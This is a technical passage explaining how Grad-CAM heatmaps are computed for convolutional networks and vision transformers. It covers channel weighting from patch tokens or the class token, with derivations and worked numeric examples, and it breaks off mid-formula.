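# Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers: How Channel Weights Are Formed from Tokens, and How They Compare with Convolutional Grad-CAM

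## Grad-CAM in a convolutional network, and what a vision transformer offers in its place

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, draws a heatmap over an image to show which regions raised a neural network's score for a chosen class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Grad-CAM* for convolutional neural networks, then the standard models for image recognition. The method doesn't change the network. A forward pass gives the score, a partial backward pass gives the gradients, and simple arithmetic turns these into a heatmap.

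People mostly use the heatmap to check what a classifier relied on. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a model that distinguished doctors from nurses and whose heatmaps fell on faces and hairstyles. It had learned a gender stereotype from its training images. After they balanced the images and retrained the model, the heatmaps fell on white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves instead. Such an inference is only as reliable as the link between the heatmap and the computation behind the score, which depends on the architecture.

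Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which process an image as a list of patches. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted the design from language processing in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that no single object in a vision transformer corresponds to the convolutional feature map, so applying Grad-CAM requires choosing a substitute, and each choice gives the heatmap a different mathematical meaning.

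### Feature maps, scores and gradients

A convolutional layer passes a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with large values where the local pattern it responds to is present and small values elsewhere. "Feature map" can mean a single channel or the whole stack of channels; here it means the stack. A(i,k) denotes the activation, which is the value of channel k at position i, and N is the number of positions. In the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 network, the grid measures 14 by 14, so N is 196. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) usually follows the convolution and replaces every negative value with zero.

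The network outputs a score s for each class, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Grad-CAM uses the score before softmax because a probability also depends on the scores of all the other classes, so its gradient would mix in their effects.

The gradient g(i,k) is the derivative of the score s with respect to the activation A(i,k). It measures how fast the score would change if that activation changed slightly while the rest of the layer stayed fixed. A positive gradient means that slightly increasing the activation of channel k at position i would raise the score.

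### The procedure

Grad-CAM first averages each channel's gradients over all positions, which gives one number per channel, the channel weight:

α(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ g(i,k)

Selvaraju and colleagues call this weight a partial linearization of the network downstream of the feature map, because Grad-CAM replaces whatever the later layers do with one multiplier per channel. They chose a plain average partly on empirical grounds. Taking the maximum gradient instead raised the top-1 localization error on ImageNet slightly, from 59.65 to 59.96 percent. This error is the share of images where the top predicted class is wrong or the box derived from the heatmap misses the object. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) later substituted a weighted average.

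The second step multiplies each channel by its weight and adds the channels up, position by position:

M(i) = Σₖ α(k) A(i,k)

A ReLU then sets the negative values of M to zero. The stated reason is that the user wants to see what supports the class, and negative regions probably belong to other classes in the picture. Without this step, the localization error rose from 59.65 to 74.98 percent. These figures measure how well the heatmap falls on the labelled object, not its faithfulness, which is how well it agrees with what the output depends on, including evidence against the class.

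The last step enlarges the small grid to the size of the image by interpolation and usually rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. For a 14 by 14 grid on an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the smooth contours in published heatmaps come from the interpolation. Rescaling removes the absolute size of the values, so a class with weak support can get a heatmap as vivid as one with strong support.

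In the original work, Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail. They found that the maps became progressively worse at earlier layers, where each unit covers a smaller piece of the image.

### When the heatmap is an exact account of the score

Grad-CAM generalizes an older method, class activation mapping or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, developed for networks with one particular ending. In these networks global average pooling follows the last feature map: it reduces each channel to its mean over all positions. A single linear layer then multiplies each mean by a class weight w(k) and adds a bias b:

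s = b + Σₖ w(k) · (1/N) Σᵢ A(i,k)

Both operations are sums, so their order does not matter, and the same score is also

s = b + Σᵢ [ (1/N) Σₖ w(k) A(i,k) ]

The bracketed term is the contribution of position i. Laid out on the grid, the N bracketed terms form the class activation map, up to a constant factor. Zhou and colleagues omit the factor 1/N from the pooling, so their values are N times as large. They also set the bias to zero and report that this made little or no difference to classification.

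Now take the gradient of this score. Each activation enters it once, with the factor w(k)/N, so

g(i,k) = w(k)/N

and the position i has dropped out of the right-hand side. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) explains the result by following the backward pass, which spreads each class weight equally over all the elements that the pooling had merged. Averaging N equal numbers gives the same number back. The channel weight α(k) is therefore w(k)/N, Grad-CAM's M(i) is the bracket in the formula above, and the values of M before ReLU add up to s − b. The main text of the original Grad-CAM paper equates α(k) with w(k) outright; the derivation in its appendix includes the constant 1/N, which disappears anyway once the heatmap is rescaled.

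This works because the score is linear in the feature map, so the contributions of the positions add up to the score, and because the gradient is the same at every position, so averaging it loses nothing. A linear layer with a different weight for every position would meet the first condition but not the second. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) points out that when gradients differ between positions, Grad-CAM can give credit to an input that has no influence.

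A 2 by 2 grid with two channels is enough to check the arithmetic. Let channel 1 be (4, 0, 0, 0) and channel 2 be (0, 2, 2, 0), reading from top left to bottom right, and let the class weights be 2 and −1 with no bias. Both channels have mean 1, so the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. The gradient of the score is 2/4 = 0.5 at every position of channel 1 and −1/4 = −0.25 at every position of channel 2, and these values are also the channel weights.

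| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × channel 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −0.25 × channel 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Map before ReLU | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Map after ReLU | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The map before ReLU sums to 1, which is the score. After ReLU it sums to 2, and the two positions that counted against the class look the same as the empty one at bottom right. So even in the best case, the map sums exactly to the score only before ReLU, and users seldom see that version.

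CAM's exactness also applies only to the class score, while people usually care about the probability. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) criticizes CAM because its values do not sum to the class probability, and because two networks that compute identical probabilities can get different maps. The maps differ in this way if we add a third channel to the small example, with the value 1 at every position, and the linear layer gives it the weight 4 for every class. All class scores rise by 4, so softmax returns the same probabilities as before. The map for our class rises by 1 everywhere, to (3, 0.5, 0.5, 1), so every position appears to support the class. Rescaling the map between its smallest and largest value fixes this particular problem, as the paper notes, but this does not work in Grad-CAM if the ReLU has already cut off the negative values.

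Not every convolutional network ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, as CAM requires. Residual networks (ResNets) do, but VGG-16 ends in several fully connected layers. To use CAM on it, Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers, add a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, and fine-tune the result on 1.3 million images. Top-1 classification error rose from 31.2 to 33.4 percent. Grad-CAM doesn't require these changes, and on an unmodified VGG-16 it localized about as well as CAM. Its localization error was 56.51 percent against CAM's 57.20 when only the top prediction counted, and 46.41 against 45.14 when any of the top five did. But on such a network the Grad-CAM map is an approximation that may not add up to the class score, and localization error doesn't measure how close the approximation is.

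### The anatomy of a vision transformer

The usual reference model is ViT-B/16, the "Base" size of the vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 color values, which a learned linear projection maps to a vector of 768 numbers. The two sizes just happen to match in this configuration. The vector is a patch token, and each of its 768 dimensions is a channel, so A(i,k) now means the value of channel k in the token of patch i. The model adds a learned position embedding to every token, using a different vector for each place in the sequence.

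The transformer also adds one class token at the front of the sequence. This token starts out the same for every image and doesn't correspond to any part of the image. It collects the information the classifier uses. The resulting table of 197 tokens by 768 channels passes through 12 blocks of identical design and stays the same size throughout.

Each block has two halves. If z stands for the tokens that enter it, then

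z′ = z + attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

LN is layer normalization. For each token separately, it subtracts the mean of the token's 768 values, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each channel. Much published code attaches Grad-CAM to the pre-attention tokens, LN(z), which are the output of the first layer normalization, often named norm1.

Attention is the only part of a block in which tokens exchange information. Three learned projections turn each pre-attention token into a query, a key and a value. For a given token, the model takes the dot product of its query with the keys of all 197 tokens, divides by the square root of the key's dimension, and applies softmax. This gives 197 positive attention weights that sum to one. The token then receives the sum of all values, each multiplied by its weight. The division compensates for the large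 dot products that high-dimensional vectors tend to produce. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, shows that for vectors with random components, the variance of the dot product equals their dimension.

ViT-B/16 computes attention in 12 parallel heads. Each head has its own projections to 64 dimensions, and a further projection combines the 12 results back into 768 channels. Separate heads let a token draw on different kinds of information from different places at once, which is harder with a single head because it averages that information together.

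The interaction between a patch token and the class token matters most for Grad-CAM. The class token receives the patch's value multiplied by the patch's attention weight. A patch can therefore affect the class token through what it contributes (the value path) and through how much weight it gets (the key path). Changing one patch's key also shifts the weights of all the other patches, since the weights must sum to one.

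The "z +" and "z′ +" in the two formulas are residual additions, meaning that each half of the block computes a change and adds it to its input. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 channels to 3,072, applies a smooth nonlinear function called GELU, and reduces the result to 768 channels again.

The original design computes the class scores from only the class token, one of the 197 tokens output by the last block. It applies a final layer normalization to this token and passes the result to a classifier, which is a single linear layer after fine-tuning. The gradient of each score with respect to the last block's output patch tokens is therefore zero. Patch tokens can influence the prediction only earlier, through attention.

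The alternative is mean pooling, which averages the patch tokens and feeds the average to a linear layer, as a ResNet does. Dosovitskiy and colleagues first found that this performed very poorly, then traced the whole difference to the learning rate. When each design has a suitable learning rate, the two classify about equally well. The choice matters much more for heatmaps. With mean pooling, the score has the same form as in the CAM derivation, and *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) notes that CAM applies directly, with the patch tokens serving as the feature map. CAM also remains exact, provided that the heatmap uses the same tokens that enter the average and no further layer normalization comes between the average and the linear layer.

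### What can stand in for the feature map

With the more common class-token design, Grad-CAM has to use activations from earlier in the network. A single block of ViT-B/16 contains several candidates, which Wall and colleagues set out systematically.

| Tensor | Size | What one row holds |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-attention tokens | 197 × 768 | A token before this block's attention |
| Attention weights, per head | 197 × 197 | How much a token draws on every token |
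| Head output, per head | 197 × 64 | A token's weighted sum of values |
| Output of the second layer normalization | 197 × 768 | A token after attention, normalized |
| MLP output | 197 × 768 | The change that the MLP adds to a token |
| Block output | 197 × 768 | A token as the next block receives it |

Most of them have the right format, with positions along one side and channels along the other, but they may lack three properties that Grad-CAM gets automatically in a convolutional network.

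A convolutional network has a native grid. Each layer computes each position from its neighbors, so the layout of the image persists from layer to layer. A vision transformer's patch tokens form a list instead. The list follows the order of the patches, so a program can drop the class token and fold the other 196 tokens back into 14 rows of 14. Wall and colleagues stress that this is a step for display and does not show that the model represents space in that way. The model itself depends little on the grid. In a test with small amounts of labelled data, a ViT-B/16 without any position embeddings still reached 61.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet, against 64.2 percent with the standard ones. Attention also carries information across the whole image from the start. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads in the lowest layers that already attended to most of the image. Deep convolutional networks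 mix distant regions too, but only through many local steps. In a transformer, a bright cell in the heatmap marks the token where a channel was active, but some of that token's information may have come from elsewhere in the image. This also applies to pre-attention tokens, because from the second block onwards they contain what the earlier blocks have mixed in.

Convolutional Grad-CAM also relies on activations that are never negative. After a ReLU, zero means that a pattern is absent and a large value means that it is strongly present, so the sign of a channel's contribution is always the sign of its weight. In a vision transformer, layer normalization centers every token on zero before the learned scale and shift, and token vectors ordinarily contain values of both signs. A channel with weight −0.25 and activation −2 then adds +0.5 to the heatmap. This product may be a valid term in the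 sum, but it no longer shows that the pattern is present and supports the class, and the ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM no longer separates channels that favor the class from channels that oppose it.

Finally, convolutional Grad-CAM can rely on a score that is linear in the feature map. Mean pooling can preserve this linearity at the last layer of a vision transformer, as shown above. With a class token, the last full-width vectors through which the patches can still affect the score are the pre-attention tokens of block 12. The path from these tokens to the score includes products of queries and keys, a softmax, another layer normalization, the MLP and the final normalization, all of which are nonlinear. A gradient taken at these tokens describes how the score responds to small changes around the current activations. The products of activation and gradient need not sum to the score, and two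 patches can have quite different gradients in the same channel.

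## Averaging gradients over patch tokens

The most direct way to apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer is patch-mean weighting, which keeps the original formula and changes only its inputs. Patch tokens replace the positions of the feature map, and the dimensions of the token vectors replace its channels. Each channel weight is still a plain average of gradients, now taken over the patch tokens. Averaging loses no information when a channel's gradient is the same at every position, but in a vision transformer with a class token, the gradient usually differs from patch to patch. The usefulness of the heatmap therefore depends on what gradient information the average preserves.

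### The recipe in pytorch-grad-cam

Pytorch-grad-cam, an open-source library that Jacob Gildenblat and other contributors released in 2021, applies Grad-CAM to the pre-attention tokens. Its README, *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, recommends the layer `model.blocks[-1].norm1`, which is the first layer normalization in the last block (block 12 in ViT-B/16). For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the procedure is as follows.

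1. The forward pass stores the table of pre-attention tokens, 197 rows by 768 channels. The backward pass from the class score stores a table of gradients of the same size.
2. A short function drops the first row of both tables, which belongs to the class token.
3. The same function folds the remaining 196 rows into a grid of 14 by 14 and moves the channels to the front. The result has 768 channels of 14 by 14 values, the format of a convolutional feature map.
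4. The library averages each channel's gradients over the 196 positions, multiplies each channel by its average, and adds the channels up.
5. It sets negative values to zero, enlarges the grid to the size of the image, and rescales it.

Steps 4 and 5 are those of convolutional Grad-CAM, with the N = 196 patches as the positions:

M(i) = ReLU( Σₖ α(k) A(i,k) ), where α(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ g(i,k)

A single function, which the library calls the reshape transform and the user must supply, performs steps 2 and 3. It first removes the class token and arranges the remaining tokens in a 14 × 14 grid, with the 768 channels as the last axis. It then swaps columns with channels, then rows with channels, to put the axes in the order channels, rows, columns. Swapping only rows with channels would also put the channels first, but the columns would come before the rows. The code would run without an error and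 produce a heatmap reflected about its diagonal.

The function also has to drop every extra token the model uses. The distilled version of DeiT, a vision transformer that learns partly from another network's predictions, has a distillation token as well as a class token. Dropping only one of them leaves 197 vectors, one too many for a 14 by 14 grid.

If the user lists several layers, the library averages their heatmaps. It also has two smoothing options. One averages the heatmap over flipped and brightened or darkened copies of the image, which takes six times as long. The other replaces the sum over channels with the first principal component of the weighted activations, so the result no longer follows the formula above. The README describes both as ways to reduce noise and make the heatmap fit the object better, but neither makes the heatmap explain the score more accurately.

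Gildenblat's tutorial for the library, *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, instead uses the output of the second-to-last block for the same kind of model. This output goes directly into the last block's first layer normalization, which is the only operation between the two recommended layers. The normalization makes a considerable difference, as shown below.

### Why the last block's output gives a blank map

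The original Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer. The closest equivalent in a transformer is the output of the last block, but this choice always fails with a class-token classifier.

The classifier does not use the patch tokens at that point, so all 196 × 768 gradients are exactly zero, as are the channel weights and every value of the map. The usual rescaling then divides zero by zero. If the code adds a small constant to the denominator, the user sees a blank map instead.

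This result holds for every image, class and set of trained weights, so a blank map of this kind gives no information about the evidence in the picture. In the last block, the result also holds for the patches' head outputs, the output of the second layer normalization and the MLP output, because nothing after the attention step passes information between tokens. The pre-attention tokens don't have this problem because one attention step still lies between them and the score.

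A small change in the code, averaging over all 197 tokens instead of the 196 patch tokens, can hide the failure. At the last block's output only the class token has a gradient, so each channel weight becomes 1/197 of that token's gradient in the channel. Rescaling removes the constant factor and leaves a map weighted by the class token's gradient, which is a different method with its own rationale.

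In *LeGrad*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) include the class token in the average for their Grad-CAM baseline, though at an earlier layer. They tried the average with and without the token, found that including it worked marginally better, and considered both versions valid.

### Mean pooling and Swin

The blank map does not occur in models with mean pooling and a linear classifier. In these models, patch-mean weighting reproduces the class activation map when applied to the tokens that are averaged.

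The Swin (shifted window) Transformer belongs to this group. It computes attention inside square windows of the image and merges neighboring patches between stages, so it relies on a grid throughout. For a 224-pixel image, the last stage has 49 tokens in 7 rows of 7. Swin has no class token to drop, so the reshape transform only folds the token list into a grid and moves the channels.

For Swin, too, the library's README and tutorial recommend different layers. The README recommends the first layer normalization of the last block, as it does for a plain vision transformer, while the tutorial recommends the model's final layer normalization. The output of that final layer goes straight into the average, so its map before ReLU is an exact breakdown of the class score, apart from the bias.

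The README's choice does not have this property. The output of the first layer normalization feeds only the attention step, while the residual connection carries each token past that step unchanged. In Swin, the residual route also affects the score because every patch token enters the average, so a gradient taken at the normalized tokens includes only part of a patch's influence. In a class-token model, the same layer gives the full gradient because the patch's residual route ends in a token that the classifier does not use.

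This complicates comparisons between architectures. In a test of heatmap stability, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) uses "the standard ViT target layer" for ViT-B/16 and the terminal feature map for the other networks. No single layer would suit them all, but some of the difference between ViT-B/16 and the rest may come from the choice of layer rather than the architecture.

### A four-patch example

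An example with four patches and two channels shows what can go wrong when gradients differ between positions. Channel 1 has activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and gradients (1, −1, 0, 0). Channel 2 has activations (0, 2, 2, 0) and gradients (0, 0.8, 0, 0). Averaging the gradients gives channel 1 a weight of 0 and channel 2 a weight of 0.2.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
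| Channel 1: activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 1: gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 2: activation | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Channel 2: gradient | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation × gradient, summed | 4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch-mean map | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the score is linear in the activations, with exactly these gradients and no bias, it equals 4 + 1.6 = 5.6. Setting the activations of patch 1 to zero lowers the score to 1.6, and doing the same to patch 2 lowers it to 4. Patch 3 has no effect. But in the map, patch 1 is dark, and patch 3 is as bright as patch 2.

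Patch 1 disappears because its gradient of 1 cancels against the −1 at patch 2. That −1 had no bearing on the score as it stood, since channel 1 is inactive at patch 2. Patch 3 lights up because the average applies the gradient from patch 2 to every place where channel 2 is active. Writing the two steps of the method as one sum makes this plain:

M(i) = (1/N) Σⱼ Σₖ g(j,k) A(i,k)

Before ReLU, the brightness of patch i combines the patch's own activations with the gradients averaged over all patches. In a 14 by 14 grid, the patch's own gradient is one of the 196 in that average.

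Convolutional networks have the same weakness when they do not end in global average pooling. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* points out that each channel's contribution to the map can only copy or invert the pattern of its activations. If the gradients change the relative importance of positions within a channel, averaging them removes that information. In that paper's experiments, Grad-CAM's maps often highlighted larger and rounder areas than maps made by multiplying each activation by its own gradient.

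At the layer that the tutorial recommends for class-token models, the output of the second-to-last block, a patch token can affect the score only through the next layer normalization. Doubling all 768 of the token's values leaves the normalized output unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Scaling the token therefore does not change the score, so Σₖ g(i,k) A(i,k) is zero for every patch. The patch's own term drops out of M(i), and all of its brightness comes from the gradients of other patches.

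### What averaging removes in the last block

We can derive exactly which part of the gradient survives averaging at the pre-attention tokens of the last block. The derivation is original to this reference and builds on the standard gradient of softmax. It assumes a class-token classifier and begins with a single attention head.

Number the class token 0 and the patches 1 to N. Let a(i) be the attention weight that the class token gives to token i, so that a(0) + a(1) + … + a(N) = 1, and let v(i) be the token's value. The head output at the class token is Σᵢ a(i) v(i). Let u be the gradient of the class score with respect to this output, and define

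s(i) = v(i) · u

The number s(i), which is distinct from the class score s, measures how well the value vector of token i aligns with the direction that raises the class score. To first order, token i adds a(i) s(i) to the class score through this head.

Along the value path, a small change in v(i) reaches the head output multiplied by a(i), so the gradient at v(i) is a(i) u, where u is the gradient at the head output. The model computes every token's value with the same matrix. Passing the gradient back through this matrix gives a(i) m at the pre-attention token, where m is a 768-entry vector shared by all tokens. The value-path gradients of two patches therefore differ only in the factor a(i).

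Averaging over the patches replaces these individual factors with one common factor, (1 − a(0))/N. The next step of Grad-CAM multiplies the averaged gradient by each token and adds up the channels. The product of m with token i is s(i), apart from a constant that comes from the bias of the value projection. The value path therefore contributes to the map

M(i) = ((1 − a(0))/N) · s(i) + constant

The map ranks patches by how well their values match the class, regardless of how much attention each one received. It is the same map that would result if the class token attended equally to every patch. Averaging the gradients is harmless in a convolutional network with global average pooling because the pooling does weight all positions equally.

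**The key path.** Let t(i) be the attention score of token i before softmax, which is the scaled dot product of the class token's query with the key of token i. The gradient of the class score with respect to t(i) is

a(i) (s(i) − s̄), where s̄ = Σⱼ a(j) s(j)

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives the same expression for the gradient of a training loss. Raising one attention score takes weight from all the other tokens, so it helps only if that token's value matches the class better than the attention-weighted mean s̄.

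Summed over all tokens, these gradients give s̄ − s̄ = 0, an identity that *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) also states for a single head. The query and the key matrix are the same for every token, so at the pre-attention tokens each of these numbers multiplies one fixed vector, and the gradients still cancel. An average over the patches leaves out the class token's term, and what remains is that term with its sign reversed. Adding the remainder to the value path gives the full map before ReLU:

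N · M(i) = (1 − a(0)) s(i) + a(0) (s̄ − s(0)) t(i) + constant

Some information about attention returns through t(i), which equals the logarithm of a(i) up to a constant. But the coefficient of t(i) depends on the class token and the mean s̄, not on patch i. It can be negative, and then patches with more attention become darker. It is close to zero when the class token attends little to itself, or when the class token's value matches the class about as well as the average does.

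An example with three patches shows the sizes involved.

| Token | Attention a | Match s | a × s | Key-path gradient a(s − s̄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.0100 |
| Patch 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.0350 |
| Patch 2 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | −0.0855 |
| Patch 3 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.0405 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.95 | 0 |

Patch 1 adds 14 times as much as patch 3 through this head. But the value path of the averaged map gives each patch 0.8 times its match, which is 0.8, 0 and 4 for patches 1, 2 and 3 before division by N, so patch 3 is five times as bright as patch 1. The key path has a coefficient of only −0.01 and changes the difference between patches by at most 0.04, which is too little to make patch 1 brighter than patch 3.

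Key-path gradients can be small even before averaging. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient at an attention score is nearly zero when the tokens that share the attention have similar effects on the output, because the gain from attending more to one token cancels the loss from attending less to the others. If several patches show the same object, each may have a key-path gradient near zero even though the model depends on them as a group.

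**Several heads.** With the 12 heads of ViT-B/16, the contributions add up. Writing h for the head,

N · M(i) = Σₕ [ (1 − aₕ(0)) sₕ(i) + aₕ(0) (s̄ₕ − sₕ(0)) tₕ(i) ] + constant

The value path now multiplies each head's match by the total attention that the head gives to patches. A head that attends almost only to the class token therefore has little influence on the map, which is reasonable. But a head that attends to one corner of the image influences the brightness of all 196 patches by the same rule, even though patch i contributes Σₕ aₕ(i) sₕ(i). Element-wise weighting keeps the factor aₕ(i) for each patch.

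The formulas are exact for this one layer, but the vector u is a local gradient taken through an MLP and two layer normalizations, so the terms a(i) s(i) need not add up to the class score. In earlier blocks, a patch also affects the class token through other patches, and the simple form no longer holds. With mean pooling, each patch also acts through its own query. If a mean-pooled model has no class token, the key path cancels completely in the average, while the query path remains. Including the class token in the average also removes the key-path remainder but adds the class token's query gradient.

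The formulas also don't determine how far off the map will be for a trained model. If the patches with the most attention also have the best-matching values, ranking by s(i) gives nearly the same picture as ranking by a(i) s(i), and the map may localize the object well. It would also localize the object well if the values on the whole object matched the class but the model used only a small part of it. Good localization is therefore weak evidence that the lost factor a(i) was unimportant.

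### Signed activations and the position of zero

At the pre-attention tokens, activations of both signs are not the only difficulty for Grad-CAM's final ReLU: the position of zero is itself partly arbitrary. Let n(i,k) be the standardized value of channel k at patch i, and let γ(k) and β(k) be the learned scale and shift of the layer normalization. The map before ReLU is

M(i) = Σₖ α(k) γ(k) n(i,k) + Σₖ α(k) β(k)

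The second sum is the same for every patch, so it does not change their ranking, but it affects how many remain visible after ReLU. If the first sum gives four patches the values 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, a second sum of 0.2 leaves three visible, and a second sum of −0.2 leaves one.

The shift can also change without any change in what the model computes. The pre-attention tokens feed only the query, key and value projections, each of which adds a bias. If every β(k) were set to zero and its effect moved into those biases, the network would return the same scores for every image and have the same gradients at this layer, but the heatmap could grow or shrink. The objection to CAM in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, that equivalent networks can receive different maps, therefore also applies here, and rescaling the map before ReLU again removes the difference. The scale γ(k)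 does not cause this problem, because moving it into the projections changes the activation and gradient by factors that cancel.

### Mixed tokens and bright backgrounds

Even an exact map of token contributions may not show how much each image region contributed, because eleven attention steps have mixed information between the patches before block 12.

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* measured such mixing on ImageNet photographs with boxes around the labelled objects. The study applied the classifier of each of five pretrained networks separately to every cell of that network's final grid. At least one cell outside the boxes yielded the correct class in 89.2 percent of images for Swin and 90.3 percent for MaxViT, a network that combines attention with convolutions. For three convolutional networks, the share ranged from 34.5 to 55.3 percent.

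When the study covered up the objects, the figures for Swin and MaxViT fell to 35.8 and 37.9 percent, so most of the class evidence in their background cells had depended on the visible object. The figures for the convolutional networks fell much less, to between 24.6 and 34.7 percent. None of the five networks is a plain vision transformer with a class token, so the percentages do not carry over to ViT-B/16. But they suggest that even where the class activation map is exact, a background cell can be bright only because attention has moved information about the object into it.

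Earlier layers partly avoid this problem because fewer attention steps have mixed their tokens. In the supplement to *LeGrad*, Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 works best at layer 8 of 12. Wall and colleagues also saw more plausible localization at intermediate layers than at the last one, in examples from a single photograph. In convolutional networks, by contrast, Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps became worse towards the earlier layers. Using an earlier layer has a drawback in transformers too, because a single averaged gradient must approximate more nonlinear computation between the tokens and the score.

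Published examples of scattered maps are common, but they are hard to interpret. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 highlights the flower in one example, but its maps for the other three are sparse or scattered over the background. The paper uses these examples to promote a competing method, and they don't show how much of the failure comes from averaging and how much from mixing.

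High-norm tokens are another possible cause. These are patch tokens, often in plain areas of the background, whose vectors are much longer than the rest. Since M(i) is a dot product of the channel weights with the token, a longer token gives a proportionally larger value, positive or negative. A patch can therefore stand out through its length alone at a block output, which is the layer the tutorial recommends. This cannot happen at the pre-attention tokens, because layer normalization gives every token the same length, √768 or about 27.7, before the learned scale and shift.

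There is little direct evidence, and it is mixed. In *LeGrad*, Bousselham and colleagues observed that raw attention maps often highlight a few background pixels, where gradients with respect to attention are minimal. The supplement extends this to "register" tokens, which receive much attention but supposedly have little effect on the decision, but it gives no measurements. In the derivation's notation, the gradient with respect to an attention weight is s(i). If it were near zero for such patches in the last block, patch-mean weighting would tend to leave them dark, and losing a(i) would be an advantage. However, *LeGrad* computes gradients from a separate score at each layer and averages them over all receiving tokens, so its results do not test this directly.

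The same supplement reports the opposite pattern for SigLIP, an image-text model that pools its patch tokens with an extra attention layer. Every explanation method the team evaluated on it, including Grad-CAM, highlighted background regions that seemed not to depend on the input. The team computed a second map for the uninformative prompt "a photo of" and blanked out every location where that map exceeded 0.8. This removed the artifact from the heatmaps but did not show whether long token vectors had caused it.

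## Weights taken from the class token, or kept separate for each token

Patch-mean weighting gives all patches the same channel weights, even where their gradients differ, and it produces a blank map when applied to the output of the last block. Other adaptations take the weights from the gradient at the class token, average each token's gradients over its channels, or multiply every activation by its own gradient without averaging.

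The four-patch example from the previous section shows how much these choices matter. Channel 1 has activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and gradients (1, −1, 0, 0). Channel 2 has activations (0, 2, 2, 0) and gradients (0, 0.8, 0, 0). If the score is linear, patch 1 contributes 4, patch 2 contributes 1.6, and patches 3 and 4 contribute nothing. The table adds a class token with an assumed gradient of 0.5 in channel 1 and 0.1 in channel 2. All values in the table are from before the final ReLU.

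| Weighting | Value of patch i | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch mean | Σₖ α(k) A(i,k) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Class token | Σₖ g(0,k) A(i,k) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Token-wise | w(i) Σₖ A(i,k) | 2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Element-wise | Σₖ g(i,k) A(i,k) | 4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| LayerCAM | Σₖ max(0, g(i,k)) A(i,k) | 4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

### Channel weights from the class token

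Class-token weighting replaces the average with a single gradient. With the class token as number 0, the weight of channel k is g(0,k), and the map is

M(i) = ReLU( Σₖ g(0,k) A(i,k) )

The class token supplies the weights, but the map still covers only the patches. Wall and colleagues treat class-token weighting and the patch mean as the two logical ways to weight token vectors. The main advantage of class-token weighting is that it works at the output of the last block. The classifier uses the class token there, so that token has a gradient even though the patches have none.

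In the example, patch 1 is correctly the brightest, but only because the assumed gradient in channel 1 is positive. If that gradient were −0.5, patch 1 would be the darkest. Patches 2 and 3 remain equally bright because each channel still has one weight for the whole image.

The method assumes that a channel means the same thing in the class token as in a patch token. This is plausible because all tokens pass through the same normalizations, projections and MLPs, and the class token collects information from the patches' values. But the class token starts from its own learned vector, and nothing forces the two kinds of token to use a channel the same way.

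The assumption is weakest at the last block's output, which is where the method is most useful. If training uses only the class score, it never corrects the patch tokens at that point. The last block's MLP, for example, processes every token, but the classifier doesn't use its outputs for the patches, so the MLP is trained only through its effect on the class token.

At this layer, a patch is bright if mixing a little of its vector into the class token would raise the score. The final layer normalization makes the score practically independent of the class token's length, so Σₖ g(0,k) A(0,k) is practically zero. The value Σₖ g(0,k) A(i,k) is then the rate at which the score would change if the class token moved a small step towards the token of patch i. The network does no such mixing after the last block, so the map shows the effect of a hypothetical change, not each patch's contribution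 to the actual score.

At the pre-attention tokens of the last block, class-token weighting has much the same weakness as the patch mean. In the previous section's notation, a(i) is the attention weight that the class token gives to token i, s(i) is how well that token's value matches the class, s̄ is the attention-weighted mean of these matches, and t(i) is the attention score before softmax. For one head, the map before ReLU is

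M(i) = a(0) s(i) + a(0) (s(0) − s̄) t(i) + Σⱼ a(j) (s(j) − s̄) tᵢ(j) + constant

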